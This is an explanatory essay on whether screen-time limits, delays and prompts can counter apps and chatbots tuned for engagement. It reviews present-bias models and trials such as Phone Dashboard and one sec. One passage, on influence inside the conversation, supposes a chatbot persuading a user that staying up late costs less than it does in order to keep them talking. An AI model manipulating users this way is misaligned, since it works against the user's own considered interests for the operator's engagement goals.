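# Can user-side commitment devices counter AI systems optimized for engagement?

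## Self-control, commitment devices and engagement objectives

A commitment device is an arrangement people make to restrict or penalize their own later choices. Examples include cutting up a credit card and taking a fixed amount of cash on a night out. People limit their phone use in similar ways, with daily time limits, delays before an app opens, and software that blocks a website until morning. Economists have studied commitment devices since the 1950s, in areas including saving, smoking and exercise, and researchers in human-computer interaction have tested them on social media and smartphones. Chatbots pose a newer problem. Their output changes with what the user writes, and the companies behind them may have tuned it to keep people talking. It is an open question whether a tool that helps someone close a video app will also help them leave such a conversation.

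Whether a purchase is a commitment device can depend on why the person makes it. A shopper who buys one candy bar instead of a box may want only one, or may be guarding against eating the rest. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic research, therefore includes the motive in its definition. The arrangement must make some later choice less attractive, or even impossible, and its purpose must be to help the person keep a plan they might otherwise break.

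Limits on apps and websites can be hard or soft. A user cannot override a hard limit while it runs. For example, the desktop program Freedom blocks websites and offers no way round the block. A user can override a soft limit, though this may take effort or carry a penalty. When time runs out under Apple's Screen Time, the user can choose "Ignore Limit" and carry on. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), a study of YouTube use, cites these two products to illustrate a dilemma: people easily get round weak enforcement, but strong enforcement often frustrates them until they abandon the tool. (Bryan and colleagues instead use "hard" for penalties in money and "soft" for penalties in conscience.) Friction is milder than a hard limit. It adds a small delay, prompt or task before or during use.

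Engagement means measured use, such as minutes, messages, sessions or days on which a user returns. If a video app logs 90 minutes for someone, the figure is the same whether the person enjoyed the time or regretted it. An engagement objective is a training signal or product target that rewards a system, or the company that provides it (the operator), for more engagement. A product team has one if its bonus depends on average daily minutes, and so does a recommender system if its developers train it to pick whatever people will watch longest. Developers can train chatbots on comparable signals. Lukoff and colleagues attribute much of the pull of social media to operators' financial interest in attention. They also cite a study in which people who tried to resist media use reported failing 76 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for smoking and for alcohol.

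### Present bias

In the textbook model of choice over time, nobody would pay to have fewer options. A person who discounts the future at a constant rate weighs next Tuesday against next Wednesday the same way today as they will on Tuesday, so they will still want to follow today's plan when Tuesday comes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that only a constant rate has this property. If people discount by distance from the present in any other way, they will generally abandon the plan that seems best today, even if nothing unexpected happens. Someone who notices this can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan, or can settle for the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up some interest.

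Most later work uses the formula that Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), took over from an earlier model of altruism between generations. Write u₀ for a person's satisfaction in the present period, u₁ for the next period, and so on. The present value of the whole stream is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is ordinary, steady discounting, and β captures present bias, the extra weight that people give to what they feel now. A β of 1 means no bias, and lower values mean stronger bias. In one of Laibson's illustrations, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99. The next period then counts for 0.594 of the present one and the period after that for 0.588, so the weight falls by about 41 percent at the first step and by only 1 percent at the second. Once the next period becomes the present, the large drop falls between it and the period that follows, and a plan that asked for patience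 "starting next week" no longer looks attractive.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), simplified the model further by setting δ to 1, which leaves β as the only source of discounting. An activity with an immediate reward v and a delayed cost c is then worth v − βc at the moment of choice. When the person considers it in advance, both reward and cost lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the activity seems worth doing if v exceeds c.

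Suppose an extra hour of late-night chat gives a user 6 units of pleasure that night but causes 8 units of harm the next day, through tiredness or lost work, and the user's β is 0.6. A day ahead, the user compares 6 with 8 and plans to go to bed. Late in the evening, the same hour is worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2 units, so the user stays. A delay that causes more than 1.2 units of immediate boredom or annoyance is enough to reverse the choice.

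If the operator makes the conversation more absorbing and the pleasure rises to 7.5, the user still would not plan the hour, since 7.5 is less than 8. In the moment, though, the hour is worth 7.5 − 4.8 = 2.7, so the friction from the delay must now exceed 2.7. Each unit of pleasure the operator adds requires another unit of friction, but only up to a limit in this model, because once the pleasure passes 8 the user would have planned the hour anyway. Stopping an unwanted hour therefore never requires more than 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 units of friction.

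A hard limit removes the hour whether it is worth 6 or 7.5 to the user. But it can also block an hour the user would have planned. If a deadline makes the chatbot's help worth 10 one evening, a limit set the week before blocks the hour and the user loses 2. Strotz thought that this kind of uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explains why people so rarely precommit.

Besides being a nuisance, a delay can remove temptation. In Laibson's model, the commitment device is an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before receiving the money. The wait moves the pleasure of spending into the future, where β discounts it along with the cost. Experiments would have to establish how long a wait must be before a chat stops feeling like "now". Laibson also saw that outsiders can undo this protection. Financial innovation gave American households quicker access to their wealth, which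 in the model can leave them worse off.

All of this assumes that the user foresees the problem. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they correctly foresee how present-biased they will be, and naive if they expect to keep their current priorities. More loosely, naivete is any underestimate of one's future bias. Only a person with some sophistication wants a commitment device, because a fully naive person doesn't worry about what they will choose later.

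A user whose β is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.9 forecasts that the net value of staying on the app at the late hour will be 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2. The user therefore expects to close the app unaided, sees no need for a device, and will turn down even a free one if it takes a minute to set up. The true value that evening is 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2, so the user stays on. With the more absorbing chatbot, the forecast rises to 7.5 − 7.2 = 0.3. The user now expects to give in and may want some help, but will think a delay that lowers that value by 0.4 is enough. The delay must lower it by more than 2.7, because the true value is 7.5 − 4.8 = 2.7.

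Without a commitment device, awareness of one's own self-control problem can also backfire. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate, people who are sure they will give in later have less reason to hold out now, and may give in sooner than naive people, who expect to resist later.

### Commitment contracts in savings, smoking and exercise

Much of the field evidence on commitment devices concerns money and health. It applies to social media and chatbots only by analogy, but it gives a fair idea of who accepts a commitment and what happens afterwards. Many of these experiments use commitment contracts, in which a second party holds the person to the terms.

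*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28.4 percent) opened it. After a year, average savings among clients offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points relative to a control group, or about $8 per client. However, the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit. Another group of clients received a visit urging them to save but no locked account. The average gain over that group was not distinguishable from zero, although clients in the locked-account group were more likely to raise their savings by at least a fifth. J-PAL (2021),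 a network of poverty researchers, notes that such products may work partly as reminders, in which case a plain reminder might bring some of the same benefit without a lock.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers put their own money into an account for six months and lost it to charity unless a urine test then found no trace of nicotine. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed, and they deposited about a fifth of a month's income on average. A surprise test six months after the contracts ended was more informative, because nobody had money at stake any longer. Smokers who had been offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an improvement of about a third on a low base. Because this comparison includes those who refused, the difference does not merely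 reflect the signers' motivation. Still, 66 percent of the signers failed to quit.

Some failures of this kind may occur because the penalties are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John describes a savings experiment with 913 people in the Philippines in which clients chose an instalment plan and the penalty for not keeping to it. About 55 percent of these clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low. The user who believes their β is 0.9 and picks a delay worth 0.4 makes the same mistake.

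Results like these make it risky to assume that people who sign a commitment contract will benefit from it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019; journal version 2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 outright and $80 on condition that they visit the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer has no financial upside, so in theory only people who want to bind themselves should take it. At the three thresholds, 64, 49 and 32 percent did. But the researchers also offered $80 on condition of going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent took that. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. That is hard to explain as a self-control strategy, and much of it looks like noise in people's judgment of what the contracts were worth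 to them.

The members' average β was 0.55, but they believed it was 0.84, close to the two figures in the chat example. Take-up of the contracts had little to do with either number. When the researchers told some members about their own past attendance and the general tendency to overestimate it, demand for the contracts for more visits fell. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times, but the researchers estimated that the people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. Many missed the threshold and forfeited the money, and others put off their visits and then crammed too many into the final days. A flat subsidy per visit for every member would have raised attendance as much and done far more good.

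These losses come from an estimated model and from one type of contract, with an all-or-nothing penalty, whereas breaking a screen-time limit usually costs no money. The doubt about take-up applies more readily to screen-time limits. The number of people who switch on a limit is not a measure of how many it helps, and the default setting alone can change that number. In the school trial reported in *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 52.9 percent of students had the device when they had to opt out and 36.2 percent when they had to opt in, and taking it up made no difference to their behavior.

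### Three tests of whether a tool counters a system

Saying that a tool "counters" a system with an engagement objective can mean that it reduces use, brings use closer to what the user wants, or offsets the system's influence within the conversation. A tool that does one of these may not do the others.

Usage logs can show whether a tool reduces use, but they reveal little about whether the remaining use is what the person wanted. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 YouTube users in the United States, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of the goals people gave were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy clips and more educational videos. A daily cap could reduce the viewing time of someone who wants to watch different things without changing the mix of videos they watch. Similarly,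 attendance went up with the gym contracts, but the people who chose them ended up worse off.

Judging a tool by what the user wants also requires choosing between what they wanted the day before and what they want at eleven at night. O'Donoghue and Rabin favor the long-run view, meaning what a fully informed person would wish for their own future behavior. Strotz also trusted people's decisions about dates that are not near. Bryan and colleagues are less sure. They imagine a runner who bets $1,000 that she will not slow to a walk, and note that she may know more about the pain during the run than she did when she signed the bet. For ordinary overuse, the long-run view seems the better guide, particularly if the user states the goal in advance and still endorses it afterwards. It is a weaker guide when the plan was a guess about an evening that turned out differently.

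Influence inside the conversation is a separate problem, because a timer fixes when a chat ends but does not affect what the chatbot says before then. Suppose the chatbot persuades the user during the evening that tomorrow's cost will be 4 instead of 8. The hour now looks worth planning, with a net value of 6 − 4 = 2, so even a user with no present bias would stay up and see no reason to keep the limit for the following night. The present-bias model cannot represent this, since it takes pleasures and costs as given and attributes the whole difficulty to β. The savings and smoking experiments did not have to deal with this problem either. The bank in the Philippines was not trying to get its clients to break their commitments, and the locked accounts did not supply them with reasons to do so.

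## Time limits that users set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports one of the most detailed experiments on self-set phone limits. About 2,000 American adults took part for twelve weeks in 2020, and access to limits reduced their use of six tempting apps by 16 percent. Several smaller trials also found benefits from limits or similar tools. In another series of experiments, though, people who set a time limit often went on to spend more time. This research covers phones, social media, an online course and some brief tasks, but not chatbots.

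### The Phone Dashboard experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media, to avoid attracting only people worried about their use. Participants had to live in the United States, be between 18 and 64, and regularly use only one smartphone, an Android. After a first survey of 4,038 people, the researchers dropped 1,912, either because their data were unreliable or because they already used an app to limit their phone use (5 percent did). They told the rest that quitting later could damage the study and asked them to either leave immediately or commit to finishing. Of the 2,048 people in the main comparison who learned which treatment they would get, 1,933 finished, a loss of 5.6 percent.

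At the start, participants spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 minutes on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Every participant installed Phone Dashboard, an app made for the study, which recorded what was on screen every five seconds. A random 60 percent could also use it to set a daily limit for any app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so users could not extend a session by raising the limit. Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before time ran out, then closed the app.

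A second random draw with five equally likely outcomes determined what the user could do next. Some people could add time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes first, and the rest could not add any that day. The last version comes close to a hard limit, although participants could permanently switch off the limit feature, and about 4 percent did.

Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but the surveys asked people how much time they wanted to allow themselves on each of the six apps and then encouraged them to enter those numbers. At some point, 89 percent set a limit that was below their earlier use on at least some days, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. People with access to limits used the six apps for an average of 22 minutes less a day than the control group. The effect was still 19 minutes in the final week, six weeks after the last survey.

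The limits would have saved 53 minutes a day across all apps if participants had otherwise behaved as before and never exceeded them. Most of the shortfall came from people adding time. The 22 minutes is an average over all five versions, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall each delay prevented. The researchers are comparing the versions in separate work, which was still forthcoming when they published a policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, in June 2026 (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026).

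For now, a direct comparison of hard and soft limits comes from gambling. Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) had 1,527 people, representative of a gambling company's customers, play an online game in which they chose how much risk to take. Asking players to set a limit made them more cautious even when the limit turned out not to bind, and hard limits reduced risk-taking only slightly further. Part of the effect may therefore come from the act of choosing a limit. It is less clear that this would hold on a phone, where people face the same temptation every evening.

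Participants spent some of the time they saved on the six apps on other apps. Their use of other phone apps, on which they were less likely to have set limits, rose by 12 minutes a day, so total phone use fell by about 10 minutes a day, or 3 percent. They also reported about 4 extra minutes on the six services on other devices, such as laptops, but that estimate is only marginally significant. Switching apps is not necessarily a failure, because participants wanted less Facebook but slightly more music and podcasts. Still, someone who limits Instagram but not a chatbot could similarly move time to the chatbot.

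A separate random draw gave a quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps during one three-week period. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, more than twice the effect of the limits, with no detectable shift to other apps. The researchers do not explain that difference. After the payments stopped, use remained 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the next three. Using the apps less evidently made it easier to use them less later, an effect economists call habit formation.

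Participants predicted quite accurately how much the bonus would lower their use, and they predicted that the reduction would last. Cutting back early would have made the bonus easier to earn, yet in the three weeks between its announcement and its start, they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day.

The researchers told people in the control group how much they had used the six apps over the previous three weeks and asked them to predict their use over the next three. A prediction within 15 minutes of the truth could earn them $1 or $5. People still guessed too low, by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. That suggests some naivete about their self-control, but less than gym members showed in the study by Carrera and colleagues. People who aren't reminded of their recent use might be further off.

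### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use of the six apps. That is about twice the reduction they measured, and the difference comes from habit.

Their model replaces the β of the earlier examples with γ, which measures temptation in dollars per hour. An hour on the apps seems worth γ dollars more in the moment than it did in advance. The effect of the bonus can be used to convert between dollars and minutes. A bonus of $2.50 an hour lowered use by 56 minutes a day, so it would take about $2.68 an hour to lower it by a full hour.

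In the first three weeks, the limits lowered use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits removed temptation completely, temptation is as strong as a payment of $1.09 for every hour on the apps (2.68 × 24.3/60). By the same conversion, the 6-minute error in people's predictions is equivalent to $0.27 an hour, so people underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

In the model, past use also builds up a stock of habit, s, that makes further use more attractive. If x is use in one three-week period, the stock in the next period is

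ρ(s + x)

where ρ is the share that carries over. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, the researchers estimate that ρ is about 0.3 and that each minute of stock adds 1.15 minutes of use. Suppose someone permanently uses the apps for one minute less a day. The stock eventually falls by ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43 minutes, which lowers use by a further 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 minutes. That second reduction shrinks the stock again, and so on. The long-run effect of removing temptation is therefore

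24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31 percent of the original 153.

So the experiment measured about half of the 48 minutes directly, and the rest is an estimate from the model. That estimate is open to some doubt. If habits weakened as the model implies, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank from about 24 minutes to 19. The researchers acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

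Other considerations point to a higher figure. Participants often overrode their limits, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation. Other methods put γ between about $1 and $3 an hour, so $1.09 is a cautious choice. The sample was younger, more educated and more female than the American adult population, and weighting it to match that population also raises the estimate. The early months of the pandemic were an unusual time to measure screen use, but the effect of the limits was fairly stable as conditions changed.

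The effect also varies widely around the average. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The 31 percent figure also does not measure how much of the problem comes from the apps' design. The researchers did not vary the apps, and γ includes anything that makes an app more tempting in the moment than it seemed in advance, whether a recommendation algorithm or the user's own boredom. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people enjoy and would choose again from features that make them want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase time spent, and they say more research is needed to tell them apart.

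The brief concludes that commitment devices can work for individual adults, particularly those who recognize a self-control problem and want to address it. Because people differ so much, the researchers prefer tools that let each person choose how much help to get, rather than uniform restrictions. They also think demand is low partly because of how the tools are presented. Only 5 percent of their original sample used a limiting app before the study, but 89 percent set a meaningful limit when a survey guided them through it. Governments could therefore require phone makers and platforms to offer better limits and prompt people to consider them, or even to turn on default limits that users can change. The researchers caution that limits without the guided setup would probably have had a smaller effect, and that short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

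### Trials with students and other volunteers

Before Phone Dashboard, Hoong set out to compare people's actual use of their phones, Facebook and Instagram with their predicted and preferred use (*The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, 2019). Hoong recruited 629 people over Facebook for six weeks and encouraged some of them to adopt a soft commitment device. Hoong found that participants persistently underestimated how much time they spent on social media. Allcott and colleagues consider the trial an important forerunner of their own and its results consistent with significant self-control problems.

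Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, measured students' achievement rather than their phone use. The 657 participants were taking a free online course hosted by Stanford University. One group received a commitment device that let them limit their time on distracting websites in advance, a second received reminders, and a third received a tool for blocking distractions.

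Students with the commitment device spent 24 percent more time on the course than the control group and were 40 percent more likely to complete it. Their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher. Patterson's working paper reports no significant difference between the control group and the groups given reminders or the blocking tool. Reminders alone achieved little here, although J-PAL suspected that savings commitments might work partly as reminders. The blocking tool's poor result also suggests that a stricter tool will not necessarily help more.

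*From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2023) tested a commercial app, Pocket Points, with 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in fall 2017. Students who lock their phones in an academic building earn points toward discounts in shops. They can also commit to keeping the phone locked for a period of at least ten minutes and earn a larger lump sum of points, which they lose if they unlock it early.

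The researchers asked a random half of the students to download the app, which raised the share who used it at least once by 25 percentage points. At the end of the semester, 724 students answered a survey, and response rates did not differ significantly between the two halves. Students who had been asked to download the app reported being less distracted by their phones in class, by 0.13 standard deviations. Because the request had led only about 31 percent of survey respondents to use the app, the researchers divided 0.13 by 0.31 and estimated that the app reduced distraction among those students by 0.42 standard deviations.

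The effect on grades was less certain. Encouraged students scored 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The increase is larger and significant when failed and incomplete courses are excluded, but that comparison is less reliable because the app might have affected who failed. Encouraged students also spent less time studying on campus, so better concentration in class may have replaced some study outside it. Because the app gives discounts for locking phones, the trial cannot separate the effect of the commitment from that of the discounts.

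Who picks the target also seems to matter. *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage* (Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial with 149 people. Of these, 55 chose to reduce their daily phone use by 10, 20 or 30 percent, 62 were assigned a target of 14 percent to match the average in the first group, and 32 had no target. According to the news site ScienceAlert, people with targets earned a small reward for each day they succeeded for 35 days, and their phones recorded their use for another 28 days without rewards.

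While the rewards lasted, people who had chosen their own targets used their phones for 49 minutes less a day than before, compared with 23 minutes less for people with assigned targets. Use in the control group rose by 11 minutes. Choosing a target may have motivated people, or it may have let them pick one they could reach. Much of the difference disappeared after the rewards ended. In the last 28 days, daily use was 16 minutes below its original level among people who had chosen their targets and 11 minutes below among those with assigned targets. Only 93 people completed the questionnaires on well-being, which showed no significant difference between chosen and assigned targets.

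### When a limit increases use

Silverman, Srna and Etkin ran ten experiments for *Does Setting a Time Limit Affect Time Spent?* (2023) and found that limits can backfire. Only one of the experiments used TikTok, according to *Are screen time limits backfiring?* by the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. In that experiment, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a daily limit with its built-in tool, and used it for two more days. Forty-five percent chose 60 minutes, the most popular limit, although most of them had been spending far less time than that. Only the 29 percent who picked the lowest option, 40 minutes, benefited.

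This experiment is weak evidence on its own. Everyone set a limit, so it compares the same people before and after they did so, and four days is a short time to separate the effect of a limit from ordinary variation.

In the other experiments, which had control groups, more than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and something dull that paid, such as transcribing text. Some of them first set a reminder for when their time on the enjoyable task should end. In most of the experiments, setting this limit did not reduce the time they spent on the enjoyable task, and often increased it, even though they lost money as a result. In one experiment, 51 percent of people thought the limit had reduced their time, 40 percent thought it had made no difference, and only 8 percent realized it had increased their time.

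The researchers attribute the extra minutes to people treating a limit as a budget. A person who sets aside $10 a month for coffee may feel free to spend all of it, including the $3 they would otherwise have kept. Similarly, people with a time limit said they felt free to spend more time on Pinterest, which partly accounted for the increase. They also felt better about additional time when it was still below the limit. Very low limits did work, as people randomly assigned to choose a limit between 10 and 40 seconds spent less time on the enjoyable task than people without a limit.

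The measure that Allcott and colleagues use for the strictness of a limit helps to explain why Phone Dashboard had a different result. For each day before the limit, they calculate

max(0, minutes of use − limit)

and take the average. Someone who usually watches TikTok for 35 minutes and chooses a limit of 60 scores zero. The limit has nothing to remove, but it may create the impression that another 25 minutes are available. In the Phone Dashboard study, by contrast, the average was 53 minutes a day, because the surveys had asked people for their ideal use and encouraged them to set limits to match. Sachdeva and colleagues expressed every target as a reduction from current use, so none could be too high.

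The tools also differed in what they did when time ran out. In the short tasks, people got a reminder they could ignore. Phone Dashboard closed the app, and most users had to wait before continuing or could not continue at all that day. A budget is less dangerous if it is hard to exceed. But one in five people in the Phone Dashboard limit group could add time immediately, and we cannot know whether they benefited too until the researchers publish separate results for each length of delay. The safest reading of both studies is that a limit should be well below current use, and that the choices an app offers are a poor guide to setting it.

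### What the participants wanted

All these people volunteered for research, and nearly all were adults. Not all of them wanted to cut down. At the start of the Phone Dashboard study, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount, and almost all the others said they used them too much. Only 23 percent were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 34 percent were not interested at all.

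The limits passed the first test, whether a tool reduces use, for the apps that people chose to restrict. They had only a small effect on total phone use, because people spent about half of the saved time on other apps.

Limits closed about a quarter of the gap between how much people used their phones and how much they wanted to. People who said they used their phones too much wished they had used them 34 percent less, which averages to about 20 percent across the whole sample. Limits narrowed that gap by about 5 percentage points. People with limits were also less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them longer than intended, and somewhat more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. A broader index of well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

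Those answers could partly reflect what participants thought the researchers hoped to hear, but their decisions about money are harder to dismiss. After three weeks with the limits, people chose between keeping them for another three weeks and receiving various sums, knowing that a few participants would get what they had chosen. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 percent gave up something, and 20 percent gave up more than $10. Many people therefore wanted the limits even after living with them. The amounts are modest, but they fit the model, in which overuse costs the average participant $4.62 over three weeks.

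Many participants in the gym study by Carrera and colleagues accepted contracts that made little sense for them, which is a reason for caution here. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for twelve weeks instead of answering a single unfamiliar question. They add that participants who set stricter limits also tended to pay more for them and to report more signs of addiction. This reply is fairly convincing, although leaving a limit in place takes no effort.

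The limits also had two to three times as large an effect on the combined survey measures among participants with an above-average wish to restrict their own use, and among those with more signs of addiction. But a voluntary tool may not reach these people. When Aksoy and colleagues asked students to download Pocket Points, those who said their phones distracted them were no more likely than others to use it, and impatient students were less likely to.

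## Delays and prompts before or during use

A time limit takes effect only after someone has used up an allowance, whereas a delay or prompt can appear every time they open an app, or at intervals during use, and still lets them continue. This suits use that people didn't really decide on, such as opening Instagram after picking up the phone to check the weather. A 30-minute limit would allow thirty such visits of a minute each. Researchers have tested these tools on social media and other phone apps, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

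A delay of a few seconds might work by interrupting an automatic act, so that the person notices what they are doing and makes a choice. The annoyance of waiting seems too small to outweigh the temptation in the earlier late-night example.

### A pause before the app opens

The best-studied tool of this kind is one sec, a phone app that a small team led by the developer Frederik Riedel has run since 2020. Users choose the apps they want to open less often. When they tap one, such as Instagram, an animation prompts them to take a deep breath and makes them wait a few seconds. They then see a message, such as how many times they have recently tried to open Instagram, and can close the app or continue.

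*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users closed the target app after 36 percent of their attempts to open it. After six weeks, they also made 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first week. With both effects combined, actual openings fell by 57 percent. Users also reported spending less time on the apps and being more satisfied with how they used them.

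Everyone in this field study had one sec installed, so there was no comparison group. People may install such an app when their use is unusually high, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway.

To find out which part of the screen mattered, the researchers ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people could watch viral clips from social media. Offering people the option not to watch, which placed no burden on the user, reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message did not.

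The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a randomized trial of one sec with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The Authority recruited them through a survey panel and schools and gave them a gift card worth about €54 for finishing, so many of them had probably not been looking for a self-control app. For two weeks, one sec only recorded their social media use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks, each participant got one of three prompts:

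- The waiting group saw a six-second breathing animation every time they opened a social media app, and then chose whether to continue.
- The planning group had to enter how many minutes they intended to stay, up to 45, every time they opened an app.
- The reflection group had to answer two questions at every fifth opening, about why they wanted to use the app and how they were feeling.

Daily use fell by 36 percent in the waiting group and 31 percent in the planning group, but hardly changed in the reflection group. For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, the first two reductions amount to about an hour. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same trial, gives slightly larger reductions of 38.0 and 33.8 percent. The comparison with the reflection group is uneven because its questions appeared only a fifth as often as the other prompts. Even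 so, participants closed the app after only 13.8 percent of the reflection questions, compared with 27.6 percent of the waiting prompts and 22.6 percent of the planning prompts. Like the online experiment, these results suggest that asking people to reflect does little by itself.

In the waiting group, the button for closing the app appeared only after the six-second wait. Participants who pressed it had already sat through the wait, so they were not closing the app to avoid it. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority concludes that the delay let them reconsider whether they wanted to use the app. The nuisance of waiting probably mattered too, since participants also tried to open the apps less often.

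The trial had no group without prompts, but the reflection group is a reasonable substitute. If the school calendar or being monitored had caused the decline, use should have fallen in that group too. A more serious gap is that one sec recorded only the apps that participants had linked to it. They may have moved some of their time to other apps or devices, as participants in the Phone Dashboard study did.

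It is less clear whether the remaining use was closer to what the teenagers wanted. Among the 208 who answered the final survey, well-being, perceived control and satisfaction with social media did not change significantly in any group. Only the waiting group reported slightly less overuse than before. The participants didn't seem to miss the lost time much. Ten percent of the waiting group and 5 percent of the planning group described the experience as negative, mostly because they could not reply to friends quickly.

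The planning prompt cut use by 38 percent among participants with more signs of addiction and by 23 percent among those with few. The waiting prompt cut use by 30 to 40 percent regardless of addiction or self-control, which suggests that people who would not look for a tool may still benefit if someone gives them one.

### Prompts during use

In the waiting group, the number of sessions fell by 59 percent, but the average session became 40 percent longer. The planning group had 38 percent fewer sessions, which were 27 percent longer. (The Authority estimated sessions, session length and total time in separate models, so the figures do not multiply out exactly.)

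Average session length can rise without anyone staying longer on a given visit. Suppose a teenager makes six visits of one minute and four of five minutes, for a total of 26 minutes. If the delay eliminates the six short visits, the average rises from 2.6 minutes to 5, although the total falls to 20. Alternatively, people may have stayed longer to avoid waiting again. The averages alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

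A prompt before opening comes too early to help someone who opens an app for a good reason and then stays for two hours. This could be common with chatbots, since a useful question can lead to a long conversation. A prompt during use, like the break reminders in some chatbots, at least arrives when the person might want to stop.

The planning group in the Danish trial saw prompts both before and during use. When the time they had entered ran out, a reminder appeared, and they could either stop or complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern, and enter a new time. They stopped after 43.5 percent of these reminders, about twice the rate at the initial prompt. But the reminders were rare because, on average, participants used only 27 percent of the time they had planned. In the experiments by Silverman and colleagues, people tended to treat a time limit as a budget to spend. The teenagers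 in the Danish trial showed little sign of this, perhaps because they chose a new time for each visit and the slider started at one minute.

Grüning and Popova (2025) registered a trial, *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement*, that directly compares the two kinds of prompt. They planned to recruit 1,600 new users of one sec and divide them equally among four groups: a delay before opening, a delay before continuing after a set time, both delays, and neither. The four-week trial was due to run in November and December 2025, but the registration gives no results. The design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier studies by including an untreated group and measuring total time, session length, dropout and switching to other apps.

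The evidence so far on prompts during use comes mainly from smaller studies. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of the app Wellspent with 70 iPhone users. Users choose the social media apps they find problematic and decide how long to use each one before a reminder appears, for example ten minutes. The full-screen reminder suggests an activity the user has picked in advance, such as reading. Users can dismiss it and continue, but it may return every few minutes.

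Half of the participants received these reminders in the second week and could keep them in the third. The other half, the control group, used their phones as usual. By the third week, the Wellspent group had reduced its daily time on the most problematic app by an estimated 29 minutes relative to the control group. That is a large effect, but only 45 people supplied screen-time data. The Wellspent group also started higher, at 77 minutes a day compared with 59, so part of its decline to 46 minutes may have been a return to normal.

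The trial's main outcome was problematic social media use, measured with six questions about signs of addiction, such as harm to work or studies. It fell somewhat more in the Wellspent group than in the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Wellspent participants did rate their smartphone use as less problematic on a single question that the researchers added to their original plan. Their confidence that they could regulate their social media use rose no more than the control group's.

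Participants stopped using the app within a minute of about a third of Wellspent's reminders. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because Wellspent issued so many reminders (19,522 in the second week, or about 80 per person per day). Someone who dismisses five in a row and stops after the sixth has accepted only one in six. Some people would also have stopped in that minute without a reminder.

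### How strict a tool should be

Some Wellspent users suggested stronger friction, such as a code to unlock an app after the limit. Another user found the reminders annoying during moderate use and lengthened the interval to avoid them. *InteractOut* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that many tools fail to produce lasting reductions in phone use because they are either too restrictive or too flexible.

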